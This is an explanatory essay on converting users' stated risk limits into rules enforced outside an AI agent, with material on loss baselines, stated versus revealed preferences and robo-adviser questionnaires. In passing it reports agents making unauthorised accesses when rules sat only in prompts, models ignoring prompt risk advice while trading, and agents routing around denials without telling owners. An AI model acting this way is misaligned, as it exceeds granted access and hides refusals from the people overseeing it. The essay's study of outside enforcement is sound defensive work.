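# Turning a user's stated risk preferences into rules an AI agent cannot override

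## From a stated preference to an enforced rule

A risk limit is the most a person is prepared to lose, spend or leave to chance. Investors give such limits to brokers, and gamblers give them to betting sites. More recently, people have begun to give them to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can take actions such as placing an order, paying a bill or deleting a file. The limit usually starts as everyday language, such as "I can't lose more than 10%" or "spend at most 200 euros a week". Ordinary program code cannot check a purchase against these words, so somebody first has to turn them into a condition that a computer can evaluate.

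The computer may then apply that condition correctly even though it is the wrong condition. Software engineers face the same problem. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the distance between an informal request and a program's exact behaviour the "intent gap", and argues that AI-written code widens it enormously.

### From attitude to outcome

Seven steps lead from what a person feels about risk to what happens to their money.

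1. A person has an attitude to risk. It mixes risk tolerance, which is how willing they are to accept losses for the chance of gains, with risk capacity, which is how much they could lose without serious harm, given their income, savings and time horizon.
2. The person states a preference, in words or in answers to a questionnaire. Their actual choices may imply a different one, the revealed preference.
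3. Somebody measures or interprets the statement. Elicitation is the general name for procedures that find out a person's preferences, whether by interview, questionnaire or a series of choices between bets.
4. Somebody writes a formal constraint: a rule precise enough for a program to decide, for each action, whether it is allowed.
5. A programmer, or a language model, codes the rule, and settles along the way which prices the program reads and how often.
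6. The code blocks some actions and lets the rest through.
7. The world produces an outcome.

The owner's sentence is about step 7, but the rule works at step 6. A program can refuse to buy a share but cannot stop its price from falling, so whoever writes a loss limit has to guess which actions to block to keep losses small.

*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests language models by having them manage a simulated million-dollar portfolio of large US shares, with a program that turns the client's words into limits. "Conservative" becomes at most 5% of the money in any one company, at most 30 companies, and 10% in cash. These limits are sensible, but none of them caps losses. If 90% of the money is in shares and those shares fall 12% overall, the account loses 10.8%. A client who said "conservative" and meant "I can't lose more than 10%" would be past their limit even though the portfolio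 passed every check.

Some sentences should not become rules. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) converts long written instructions for agents into machine checks, but only where a sentence meets four conditions: a machine can decide whether it holds, there is lasting evidence to decide it from, there is a definite point in the work at which to check it, and the original sentence could be deleted without losing any of its meaning. Any other sentence stays as text, because forcing it into a rule would "silently discard undecidable semantics". "I can't lose more than 10%" does well on the first two conditions, since an account has a balance and 10% is a number. The fourth is harder to meet, because "can't" may mean that the owner could not pay the rent or that they could not sleep, and a rule containing only the number would lose either meaning.

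### Faithful translation

For any situation an agent may face, let M be the set of available actions the person would allow, and E the set the enforced rule allows. The rule faithfully translates the person's preferences if M and E are the same in every situation that can arise. Otherwise, the rule wrongly allows any action in E but not in M, and wrongly blocks any action in M but not in E.

A single set of rules can block both too little and too much. The AI company Anthropic gives examples in its documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent. A user who never wants the agent to upload code to a shared repository can forbid commands that begin with "git push", but the rule misses the same command with an option inserted before "push", which only another rule or setting can then stop. A user who forbids every command of Amazon's cloud tool also blocks the one that only lists files,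 even if a narrower rule permits it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes much the same standard under the name "mutual entailment", which requires the written instructions and the formal policy to agree on every decision in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly because natural language is ambiguous, so any automatic comparison of the two gives only a probable answer. Mutual entailment also compares a text with a rule, whereas M is in the user's head, which is why *Intent Formalization* treats the user as the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Even the user may not know, because most people have never considered questions such as whether their agent may buy more of a falling share. Until they do, M has no definite boundary there.

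Owners tend to notice a rule that blocks too much before one that allows too much, because a purchase fails or a task stops halfway and somebody complains. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring program, FORGE, that handles actions in the typical way. It returns a denied action to the agent with an explanation and simply releases an allowed one. A wrongly allowed action therefore leaves the same trace as a rightly allowed one. The owner discovers the mistake only if the action ends badly, and may then blame the market rather than the rule. Owners will probably loosen their rules more often than they tighten them, since nearly all the complaints they hear are about refusals.

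There are exceptions. FORGE's explanation goes to the agent, which may find another way and never mention the refusal to its owner. In Claude Code, banning a whole tool hides it from the model, so the model does not try to use it and no refusal occurs.

A silent change of intent occurs when a rule enforces something other than what the person meant, without producing an error or warning. If a client's free-form description is contradictory, or the language model's interpretation of it is uncertain, the program of Cai and colleagues flags the request and defaults to its "balanced" limits, which the client never chose. Anyone who looks at the flag can correct the limits. The missing loss limit under "conservative" is a silent change, because the program raises no flag for it.

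### What the agent cannot override

An owner can put a limit in the model's instructions, such as "never let the account fall by more than 10%". This instruction is part of the input, along with the rest of the context, from which the model generates its next action. It makes a compliant action more likely but does not guarantee one.

A developer can instead put the limit in a separate program between the model and the broker. When the model proposes an order, the program looks up the balance and the open positions, evaluates the rule, and either forwards the order or refuses it. The program applies the rule even if the model has misunderstood it, forgotten it or found an argument against it. This is enforcement outside the model, and it is what "cannot override" means here. The owner can still change the rule, but the model cannot take an action that the rule forbids.

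Palumbo and colleagues compared the two arrangements in a multi-agent drug-safety system. With the access rules written in the prompt, the agents made 40 unauthorised accesses over 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still gave the right answer in all 15 trials.

Models often comply with stated limits without an outside check. Cai and colleagues collected 90 portfolios that five language models had proposed under the "balanced" limits of 10% per company and 20 companies. None breached either limit, although in 24 of them the largest holding was exactly 10%. They kept the outside check anyway, reasoning that compliance with two simple limits is poor evidence about tighter limits or other models. That seems right, and the check is useful even with a model that usually complies, because its owner no longer has to rely on it complying every time.

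Developers have been slow to build such checks, even where losses can be very large. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 systems in which a language model can place orders for options, some of which carry unlimited potential losses. Ten of the 22 enforce some limit outside the model before a trade. Four calculate the largest possible loss and cap it.

The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the check and the facts the check relies on are true. For example, a program that reads yesterday's balance will enforce an outdated limit. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, notes that many of them state their rules formally but none includes a proof that its enforcement is correct.

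Even if all of that holds, the owner knows only that the agent will obey the rule, not that the rule is the one they wanted. Palumbo and colleagues write that if a policy leaves out a condition, enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent". Mathematical proofs about software have the same limit. *Requirements Development and Formalization for Reliable Code Generation* (2025) points out that code can provably match its specification and still be wrong for the user if the specification missed what the user meant.

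In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six language models each received 10,000 dollars of real money and traded for 57 days on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. According to *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the models frequently ignored the risk advice in their prompts, and only the controls written in code held, including a cap of 15% of the account on any one market. Even with that cap, the six accounts lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi, the main exchange. If an owner had said "I can't lose more than 10%," all six accounts would have broken that limit, and no violation would have been recorded.

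### The 10% account

Suppose someone opens an account with 10,000 euros, tells an agent "I can't lose more than 10%", and neither adds nor withdraws money. The account rises to 12,000, falls to 10,700 and ends at 9,800.

| Account value (euros) | Change since the start | Fall from the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 12,000 | +20% | 0% |
| 10,700 | +7% | 10.8% |
| 9,800 | −2% | 18.3% |

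The owner has lost 200 euros, or 2%, from the starting balance of 10,000, and the account is still 800 euros above the limit of 9,000. If the loss is measured from the peak of 12,000 instead, it is 2,200 euros, or 18.3%, and the limit is 10,800. The account had already fallen below that limit at 10,700, when the owner was still 700 euros ahead.

Suppose the agent proposes to buy another 500 euros' worth of shares when the account stands at 10,700. A rule that measures losses from the starting balance allows the order, and an owner who meant losses from the 12,000 peak gets no sign that the program uses a different baseline. A rule that measures losses from the peak and stops purchases refuses the order, and an owner who meant losses from the original 10,000 will soon ask why the agent has stopped buying while the account is in profit.

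Regulators also differ in how they measure losses. European Union law requires firms to tell clients when a managed portfolio has fallen by 10%, and *Post-sale reporting* (2017), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, measures the fall from the portfolio's value at the start of the reporting period. A portfolio that starts the period at 100,000 triggers a notice at 90,000 and another at 80,000. If it starts the next period at 70,000, the first notice comes at 63,000. The American definition for funds that trade commodity contracts, in eCFR's *§ 4.10 Definitions*, measures the worst decline from the peak but uses only month-end values. If the account above touched 12,000 in the middle of a month, but its month-end values were 10,000, 10,700 and 9,800, the peak is 10,700 and the worst decline is 8.4%. The same account therefore has three defensible loss figures, only one of which is above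 10%.

The sentence leaves at least five things open: the starting point, the period, whether the limit covers each holding or the whole account, whether it must hold with certainty or only with some likelihood, and what should happen when the account reaches it. Even with two possible answers to each, the sentence can fairly be read as 32 different rules.

The loss allowance resets with each reporting period. The European period is usually three months, so an account that lost 9% in each of four quarters would finish the year 31% down without triggering a notice. Deposits also complicate the calculation. Suppose the holdings fall from 10,000 to 9,000 while the owner pays in 1,000, so the balance still reads 10,000. If the new money stays in cash, ESMA has the firm exclude it, and the fall is 10%. If the owner invests it and it keeps its value, the firm adds it to the starting figure. The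 fall is then 1,000 out of 11,000, or 9.1%, and no notice is due.

A loss limit can apply to the whole account or to each holding. If an account has ten holdings of 1,000 euros each and one falls by 40%, the account loses 4%. That would not trigger a 10% limit on the account, but a 10% limit on each holding would have been triggered much earlier. European law uses both. For leveraged products, which magnify gains and losses, the 10% threshold applies to each instrument and is measured from its original cost, according to an ESMA answer that Better Regulation reproduces.

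Taken literally, an owner who says "I can't lose more than 10%" can put at most a tenth of the money into shares, because a share can fall to zero. Most people who say this probably mean something looser, such as that a loss that large should be very unlikely in a given month, which is roughly what banks express as value at risk.

The owner also has to say what the program should do at the limit, such as sell, stop buying, or ask. Raven-Agent, the trading program that Wang and colleagues built, has two loss limits. When a single position has lost a fixed share of its cost, the program closes it. When the whole account has fallen far enough from its highest value, the program stops buying but keeps what it holds, which can go on falling. The European rule requires only a message, but Financial Planning Today's *FCA confirms permanent axe for 10% portfolio drop rule* reports that Britain's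 regulator has permanently dropped its version after steady criticism from advisers, who said it created needless paperwork and unsettled investors.

ESMA's *Post-sale reporting* (2018) gives an example in which a portfolio drops from 100,000 euros to 90,000, climbs to 92,000 and drops to 89,000. The firm owes the client one notice, for the first fall. If an agent's owner answered "carry on" at 90,000, the agent would need instructions on whether that answer still applies at 89,000.

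## Telling an agent how to take risks: words against choices

An owner who cannot put their attitude to risk into words may still be able to show it by giving the agent a record of what they have bought, declined or bet on, and letting it infer the pattern. The agent would then be relying on revealed preferences rather than stated ones. It is not obvious which kind is the better guide, since people know things about themselves that no short record contains, but may describe those things badly.

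Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with choices in an online experiment and analysed the results of 267 people. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. A lottery was a set of dollar prizes with the chance of winning each. While they could still see those choices, participants wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose on their behalf. They then chose from 13 new pairs similar to the original ones.

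The researchers set up two agents for each person, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One was given the person's original choices and the other only the written instruction. Both had to predict what the person would pick in the new pairs. A random draw selected one decision, made by either the participant or an agent on their behalf, and the participant received whatever the chosen lottery paid, so a careless instruction could cost its writer a few dollars. Participants did not know that their new choices would serve as the test, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions.

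| What the predictor had to go on | Share of new choices predicted | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% | 8.5 |
| Two easy choices | 68% | 8.8 |
| The person's written instruction | 71% | 9.2 |
| A description written by Claude from the 13 choices | 73% | 9.5 |
| All 13 choices | 74% | 9.6 |
| A standard economic formula fitted to the 13 choices | 75% | 9.8 |

The agent given the full record of choices predicted better than the agent given the instruction. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. The more important result is in the top row, where an agent that knew nothing about the person predicted 65% of the choices. The instruction added only six percentage points to that and the full record nine, so most of either agent's correct predictions required no information about the person. Both agents still missed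 between three and four choices in 13, although no method could reach 100%, because people often choose differently when they face the same choice twice.

Two choices were enough to match the instruction, provided they came from the harder pairs or from those designed to expose departures from standard theory. Two easy choices were not enough, presumably because nearly everybody answers them alike. In one easy pair, for example, one lottery paid 4 dollars or 2 dollars and the other paid 3 dollars or 1 dollar, and the better lottery also had the higher chance of its top prize.

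### Why the instructions fell short

Either the participants wrote poor instructions or the agent misread good ones. To find out which, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each person's 13 original choices and the guidance the participants had received, and had it write the instructions instead. An agent using Claude's instructions did about as well as one using the choices themselves. Written instructions can evidently convey the information in the choices, so the problem was what the participants wrote.

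"Highest" and "chance" appeared five times as often in the participants' instructions as in Claude's, while "expected" and "value" appeared seven times as often in Claude's. The participants also wrote much less, averaging 239 characters, perhaps 40 words, compared with Claude's 1,546 characters. Some of the gap may therefore reflect effort rather than self-knowledge, and people who wrote for longer might have closed it. It is also unclear whether the participants would have recognised themselves in Claude's version. That would be worth testing, since an owner can read and correct a description but can do little with a list of 13 lottery choices.

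The results varied a good deal from person to person. The agent given the choices was more accurate for 46% of people, the agent given the instruction was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. With only 13 test questions, one lucky prediction changes a person's score by nearly eight percentage points, so some of these wins are probably due to chance.

Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Although 82% picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, their expectations were wrong. Those who chose the agent that followed their own instruction believed it would predict their choices better, but on average it predicted them worse.

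This change of meaning happens at the first step, when users put their attitude to risk into words, and they are badly placed to notice it. The agent accepts a poor instruction as readily as a good one. Ellis and Huang could measure the loss only because they could compare the predictions with a second set of choices, which nobody collects for an ordinary user.

The main results held when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced Claude in the analysis. However, GPT-5.4 reached only 71% with descriptions it wrote itself, no better than with the participants' own, and 74% with Claude's, so having an AI write the instruction helps only if the AI writes it well.

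The models also differed when agents received both the instruction and the choices. In roughly a quarter of cases, the two sources pointed to different lotteries, and Claude then followed the instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. An owner who supplies both therefore gets a compromise that depends on the model, and isn't told what it is. The extra information may not even help, since in an earlier version of the study, with 147 participants, the Claude agent that had both sources was less accurate than the one that had only the choices.

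### The common-ratio effect

Written instructions served some people worse than others, in a pattern related to a well-known puzzle in the study of risk. Many people choose $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40. But when both chances are divided by four, many of the same people choose a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules this out. It assumes that a person attaches a value, or utility, to each amount of money and picks the option with the highest average utility. Write u(30) and u(40) for the two utilities and set the utility of winning nothing at zero. Taking the sure 30 dollars means that

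u(30) > 0.8 × u(40).

Taking the 25% chance of 30 dollars means that

0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40).

The chances in the lower line are those in the upper line divided by four, so anyone who prefers the 30 dollars in one case should prefer it in the other. The switch in preference is called the common-ratio effect because both chances shrink by the same ratio.

Leland and colleagues put these amounts to 137 people in an experiment whose data Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) re-examined in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* Of the 137, 73 chose the 30 dollars both times, 8 chose the 40 dollars both times, 54 switched in the way just described, and 2 switched in the opposite direction. Only 11 of 137 people showed the effect when the experimenters presented the same gambles in a frequency format, so choices, too, depend on how the question is presented. Across 143 experimental designs,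 Blavatskyy and colleagues found the effect in 59% and its reverse in 10.5%.

Economists disagree about whether the switch reflects a real preference. As the chances of winning shrink, so does the difference in value between the two options, and a slightly inattentive person chooses more randomly. Someone who always prefers the 30 dollars may then pick it reliably when it is certain but miss it fairly often when it is a long shot, which looks like a switch in preference. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* by having 900 people put a money value on lotteries instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic preference of this kind.

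Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that random error distorts valuations too. They prefer a stricter test on choices, which counts the effect only where the sure amount and the long shot at the bigger prize are each chosen more than half the time. By that test, 41% of the 143 designs still show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, however, the effect and its reverse each appear 10% of the time. The effect seems to occur for some combinations of prizes and chances but not for many others.

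The dispute matters for an agent because a faithful one should copy the switch if it is a preference, but would be copying a mistake if it is a slip. The Ellis and Huang experiment scores whatever the participant chose as correct.

Six of the 13 original pairs tested for this effect and a closely related one, in either direction, so a participant could show between zero and four departures from the theory. A quarter of participants showed none, and for them the instruction and the choices worked about equally well. With each additional departure, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent given the instruction and 2.6 points lower for the agent given the choices.

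Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show the common-ratio effect have more to explain. Someone who fits expected utility theory only has to convey how much extra money makes a gamble worthwhile, but these people also have to convey how their caution changes with the odds, which few people have ever thought about. They might write "always take the sure thing", which describes their original choices well enough but doesn't cover the new pairs, where the researchers had replaced the certain payment with a 95% chance of it. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment did not test it separately.

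### Other ways of finding out

Two years earlier, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They advise against relying on hypothetical lottery choices to learn a user's attitude to risk, and consider real behaviour and general self-reports better evidence. They describe three ways an agent could learn this attitude. It could imitate what the user has done, follow what the user says about themselves, or fit a model to the user's ratings of options, which in risk research usually means choices between lotteries.

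| Method | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General question | Rates their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 | Too coarse to settle a particular decision |
| Written instruction | Describes how the agent should choose | People leave out what they cannot articulate |
| Record of behaviour | Nothing new | Often omits the options the person turned down |
| Lottery pairs | Chooses between two gambles, repeatedly | Needs a formula to turn choices into an attitude |
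| Price list | Chooses on each line of a graded list | Tiring, and the order of the list can sway answers |
| Ordered menu | Picks one favourite from several gambles | Gives a single snapshot |

A price list by the economists Holt and Laury shows how the more systematic methods work. Each line offers a choice between a safe option and a risky one. On the first line, the safe option pays 2 dollars with a 10% chance and 1.60 dollars otherwise, while the risky one pays 3.85 dollars with a 10% chance and 10 cents otherwise. The chance of the higher prize rises by ten percentage points with each line. Somebody who cares only about the average payout switches to the risky option on the fifth line. A cautious person switches later, so the line on which people switch measures their caution.

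Holt and Laury also compared imaginary payments with real ones. People took fewer risks when the money was real, and fewer still as the real stakes grew, but raising imaginary stakes made little difference. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell from a made-up gamble how they would behave in a real one. They add that the more cautious of two people under one lottery method may be the bolder under another.

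Their case for self-reports relies largely on a survey of 22,000 Germans, in which asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable picture of their general tendencies. They therefore propose starting with the 0-to-10 question and sorting users into five broad classes. In their travel example, an agent would get the most cautious users to the airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest users there one hour before. It could then adjust its travel decisions as it observed what the user did, without applying those adjustments to investments or health.

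Much of the conflict is only apparent. The objection to lottery choices applies mainly to hypothetical ones, and the participants in the 2026 experiment played for money. They also faced the same kind of decision in the test as in the original pairs, and Clatterbuck and colleagues rate behavioural data highly when it comes from the kind of decision the agent will make. A free-form instruction about lotteries also differs from a 0-to-10 rating, which Ellis and Huang did not try as a source for their agents. The 2024 report itself warns that instructions will fail users who do not know their own attitude to risk or cannot describe it.

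Researchers disagree about how useful a handful of lottery choices is outside the laboratory, and the larger body of evidence favours the sceptics. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference from more than 579,000 respondents who had answered more than once. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks and only 0.25 for lotteries and similar tasks.

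The two kinds of measure also barely agree. The correlation between them was around 0.1 or lower, so one explains at most about 1% of the variation in the other. According to Bagaïni and colleagues, random error is not the main reason, which suggests that the measures pick up different things. The 74% match rate comes from predictions about similar lotteries within a single session, so it gives little reason to expect that 13 lottery choices would tell an agent how to handle somebody's pension next year. A record of the person's real choices looks like the best source for an agent that repeats one narrow task. If the agent works across several areas, the crude general question may be safer, even though the answer will not tell the agent whether to make a particular purchase.

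### Models that guess

*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) tested how well language models infer risk attitudes from choices. It used simulated decision-makers whose preferences were fixed in advance, so the right answers were known. Recommendations improved with more choice data, but unevenly. GPT learned ordinary risk aversion better than disappointment aversion, an extra dislike of results that fall short of expectations. Gemini did best where disappointment aversion was strong, and Claude handled the widest range of preferences. How well a user's choices are translated thus depends on whether the model suits that user's type of risk preference, and most users don't know their type or which types their model handles well.

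A model can also guess a person's risk preferences from their demographic details. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) gave two small open models written portraits of 400 invented people. One model, Llama, classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. The paper considers this reasonable because earlier studies found a difference in the same direction. But the people were invented, so there was no way to check whether any individual guess was right, and labels this lopsided look more like stereotypes than measurements. On more complex gambles, both models gave men and women, young and old, nearly the same risk attitude. Larger models may do better, but an agent that used such guesses to fill gaps in a user's instructions would be enforcing preferences that are not the user's.

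### A prediction is not a limit

The lotteries in the Ellis and Huang experiment paid between nothing and 47 dollars, so nobody could lose money. An instruction like "I can't lose more than 10%" is about losses, often of sums that matter to the user, and choices between small winnings are weak evidence of how someone feels about such losses.

The match rate also treats all errors alike. An agent that picks the wrong one of two nearly equal lotteries scores the same as one that makes a costly mistake. A risk limit is meant to prevent rare, costly mistakes, and an agent that matches its owner's choices 99% of the time could still ruin the owner with the remaining 1%.

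Neither agent worked under an enforced rule. A developer who wanted to turn such predictions into a formal constraint would have to pick a cut-off, for instance by blocking any action with less than a 5% predicted chance of the owner accepting it. The 5% would itself be a preference about risk, and somebody would have to state it. A price list comes closer to providing a rule, because its switching line already separates what the person accepts from what they refuse.

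Another difficulty with learning limits from behaviour is that people often set limits because they do not trust their own future choices. An agent that studied the accounts of someone who regularly overspends would correctly predict more overspending, and a rule fitted to that record would permit it. A stated weekly budget of 200 euros may predict that person's spending badly and still be the right limit to enforce. Clatterbuck and colleagues allow for users who want an agent to follow their stated preferences rather than their behaviour. Ellis and Huang chose small lotteries partly to avoid such conflicts in their experiment, and acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when the two conflict.

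## Robo-advisers: questionnaires, suitability rules and portfolios

A robo-adviser is an online service that asks people about their finances and their attitude to risk, then uses a program to recommend an investment portfolio or manage one for them. Robo-advisers managed about two trillion dollars in 2025. The first ones opened around 2010, long before AI agents could place an order, so researchers have had time to examine how they turn clients' answers into investments.

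Most robo-advisers score a client's answers to a questionnaire, use the total to assign the client to a risk class, and match that class to one of a few ready-made portfolios. The program then buys and sells from time to time to keep the portfolio close to its planned mix.

### From answers to a portfolio

Firms rarely publish their scoring rules, but *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the rules of a Chinese firm with about 150,000 clients and 20 billion yuan under management. New clients answer 11 questions about their knowledge, experience, age, income, savings, debts, plans and attitude to losses. The points for their answers add up to a score between 18 and 89, which places each client in one of five classes.

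| Class | Score | Clients in the 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| C1 (most cautious) | 18–19 | 239 |
| C2 | 20–28 | 3 |
| C3 | 29–38 | 18 |
| C4 | 39–68 | 3,149 |
| C5 (boldest) | 69–89 | 3,732 |

Of the 7,141 clients in a trial that the researchers ran with the firm, 96% were in C4 or C5, only 21 people were in C2 or C3, and the rest were in C1. Most of those in C1 probably got there through a single rule. If a client says they would prefer a 4% return with no loss of the original sum, the program caps their score at 19, whatever their other ten answers.

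The class then limits what the client can buy. The firm rates its products from R1 to R5, and a client in C4 who tries to buy an R5 product gets a reminder that it is too risky for their class. To go ahead, they must either retake the questionnaire and reach C5 or contact customer service and insist, though only 19 people in the trial bought R5 products while still in C4. The client can therefore lift this formal constraint by answering differently. Somebody who has just been refused a product has an obvious reason to claim more risk tolerance the second time, so their new class may reflect what they wanted to buy more than the losses they would accept.

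The question about losses offers five combinations of return and maximum loss: 4% with no loss, 6% with 2%, 10% with 7%, 15% with 15%, and 30% with 40%. A client who "can't lose more than 10%" has to choose between a limit of 7% and one of 15%. The program converts the choice into points and adds them to the points from the other answers, so a client in C4 may have chosen 7%, 15% or 40%. Unless a firm manages its portfolios to a loss target, as some do, it doesn't use the client's percentage after this step.

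The Chinese firm's three automated strategies have fixed asset mixes. "Aggressive" holds 47% in shares, "Balanced" 33% and "Stable" 24%, with the rest in bonds, money market funds and alternative investments. Its clients approve each trade, whereas American robo-advisers typically trade without this approval.

These trades, known as rebalancing, can look odd to a client with a loss limit. Suppose a client puts 10,000 euros into the Aggressive mix, which is 47% shares. Shares then fall by 20%, and everything else keeps its value. The 4,700 euros in shares become 3,760, the account falls to 9,060, and shares now make up only 41.5% of it. To get back to 47%, the program buys about 500 euros' worth of shares. This is standard portfolio management because it restores the level of risk the client agreed to. But the account has lost 9.4%, so a client who said "I can't lose more than 10%" is 60 euros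 from their limit when the program buys more of the shares that just fell.

### Willingness and capacity

When a program adds up points, a high score on one question makes up for a low score on another. This does little harm if the questions all measure the same thing. Robo-advisers, however, ask about both risk tolerance and risk capacity, and a client's willingness to take risks does not make them better able to afford losses.

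An invented questionnaire has six questions worth one to five points each, three about willingness to take risks and three about capacity to bear losses. A total of 6 to 13 leads to a cautious portfolio with 20% in shares, 14 to 22 to a balanced one with 50%, and 23 to 30 to an adventurous one with 80%. A student who enjoys taking risks has 10,000 euros in savings, no steady income, and 9,000 euros in fees due next year. A wealthy client with a secure pension hates losing money.

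| Client | Willingness | Capacity | Total | Shares under the sum rule | Shares under the lower-of-two rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 15 | 4 | 19 | 50% | 20% |
| Wealthy client | 4 | 15 | 19 | 50% | 20% |

The last column comes from a different rule, which classifies the willingness and capacity halves separately and uses the more cautious result. On each half, 3 to 6 points count as cautious, 7 to 11 as balanced and 12 to 15 as adventurous. The first rule adds the points from both halves and classifies the total.

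If shares fall by 40% and the rest of the portfolio holds its value, the sum rule leaves the student with 8,000 euros, which is too little to cover the fees. The student would still have enough under the lower-of-two rule, with 9,200 euros left. The wealthy client could afford either loss but said clearly that they did not want the larger one.

The lower-of-two rule has a drawback, because measurement errors make the final class too cautious more often than too risky. Suppose a client is truly balanced on both halves of a questionnaire, which places each half one class too low 10% of the time and one class too high 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the final class is too low 19% of the time and too high only 1% of the time. Holding too few shares can also leave a client short of money over a long retirement. A firm that uses this rule has decided that taking too much risk is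 worse than taking too little, a judgement the client never made.

The Chinese firm's cap depends only on a client's willingness to take risk. A client who wants no losses goes into C1 however rich they are, but no answer about income, savings or debt sets a similar cap, so someone with large debts can make up the points on other questions.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the MiFID II directive sets the suitability rule for investment advice and portfolio management. A firm must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, their financial situation, including their ability to bear losses, and their objectives, including their risk tolerance. Without this information, it may not advise the client or manage their money. ESMA notes that MiFID II strengthened the duty to consider both risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. A questionnaire that adds points for both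 into a single score can produce a portfolio that suits only one of them, which is hard to defend under this duty.

ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) set out what the duty means in practice. National regulators must say whether they comply with the guidelines, and firms must make every effort to follow them. The guidelines apply to both human and automated advice, with some additions for robo-advisers. A robo-adviser should tell clients how far humans are involved and whether they can speak to one. It should also tell them that their answers will directly affect the investments, whether the questionnaire is the only source of information about them, and when the firm will update that information.

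Much of ESMA's guidance concerns the questionnaire. The wording should be clear and non-technical, and the layout should not steer the client towards an answer. Firms should consider the order of the questions, avoid asking about several things in one question, and generally not let clients skip questions. They should also give examples of the gains and losses that different levels of risk could bring, and assess how the client responds.

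ESMA also wants firms to avoid relying on clients' self-assessments, especially of their knowledge and experience. The Chinese firm, which is outside ESMA's jurisdiction, starts by asking for one: whether clients' investment knowledge is limited, moderate or extensive. A better question would test whether clients know, for instance, why holding a single share is riskier than holding a fund.

Firms should also have ways of checking that a client's answers are consistent. An earlier version of the guidelines told them to contact clients whose answers conflicted, and gave as examples a client with little experience and an aggressive attitude to risk, and one with a cautious profile and ambitious goals. A program that only adds up points misses such conflicts. The student and the wealthy client above both score 19, as would someone with middling answers throughout, so the score alone would not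 lead a firm to contact them.

The firm is responsible for the result. ESMA says that firms should not give the impression that clients decide what is suitable for them, or require clients to confirm that a product is suitable. This is meant to stop firms from shifting the blame to clients, and a disclaimer does not reduce a firm's duty. The guidance is in tension with the idea that only the user can say whether a rule matches their intent. But a firm can still show a client how much a portfolio might lose and ask whether they could live with that. If it asks before choosing the portfolio and takes the answer seriously, the client has a chance to spot a mistake in how their preferences were translated, without having to judge suitability for the firm.

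The suitability rules cover the questions and the final recommendation more closely than the arithmetic between them. Ross (2019), in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, notes that robo-advisers follow no prescribed norm when they evaluate risk preferences.

| Step | What ESMA asks for | What the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Clear wording, neutral layout, coverage of finances and risk tolerance | How many questions, and which answers to offer |
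| Points | Consistent assessment of the information | What each answer is worth, and whether any answer caps the total |
| Classes | A sound basis for judging suitability | How many classes, and where one ends and the next begins |
| Portfolio | Investments that suit the client | How much to hold in shares |

The EU has been trying to revise its rules for small investors through the Retail Investment Strategy, a package of laws. Mitra (2026), in *Member states split over EU retail strategy*, reported in June that the package had advanced despite complaints that it did not properly address key conditions for approval. On 12 November the European Parliament approved simpler information documents for financial products but rejected another law in the package by 15 votes, according to *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement by Renew Europe, a political group in the Parliament.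 Neither vote changed the suitability duty. The rejected law would have made people who promote investments on social media disclose their deals with the firms behind them, and the group's lead negotiator expects an indefinite delay.

### The order of the answers

ESMA advises a neutral layout, and the trial at the Chinese firm shows how much layout can matter. In late 2024 the firm gave clients one of two versions of its questionnaire, depending on whether their account number was odd or even. Both versions had the same questions and answer options, but one listed the lowest-scoring option for each question first and the other listed the highest-scoring option first.

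| | Lowest-scoring answer first | Highest-scoring answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 3,542 | 3,599 |
| Average score | 65.2 | 68.5 |
| Share in C1 | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Share in C5 | 47.9% | 56.5% |

Reversing the order of the answers raised the average score by only about three points. But the boundary between C4 and C5 is 69, close to the average, so this small shift moved many people across it. The change in order alone put roughly one client in twelve into C5, the boldest class, and halved the number in C1. The cap that protects clients who want no losses depends on a single answer, and fewer people chose that answer when it was at the bottom of the list.

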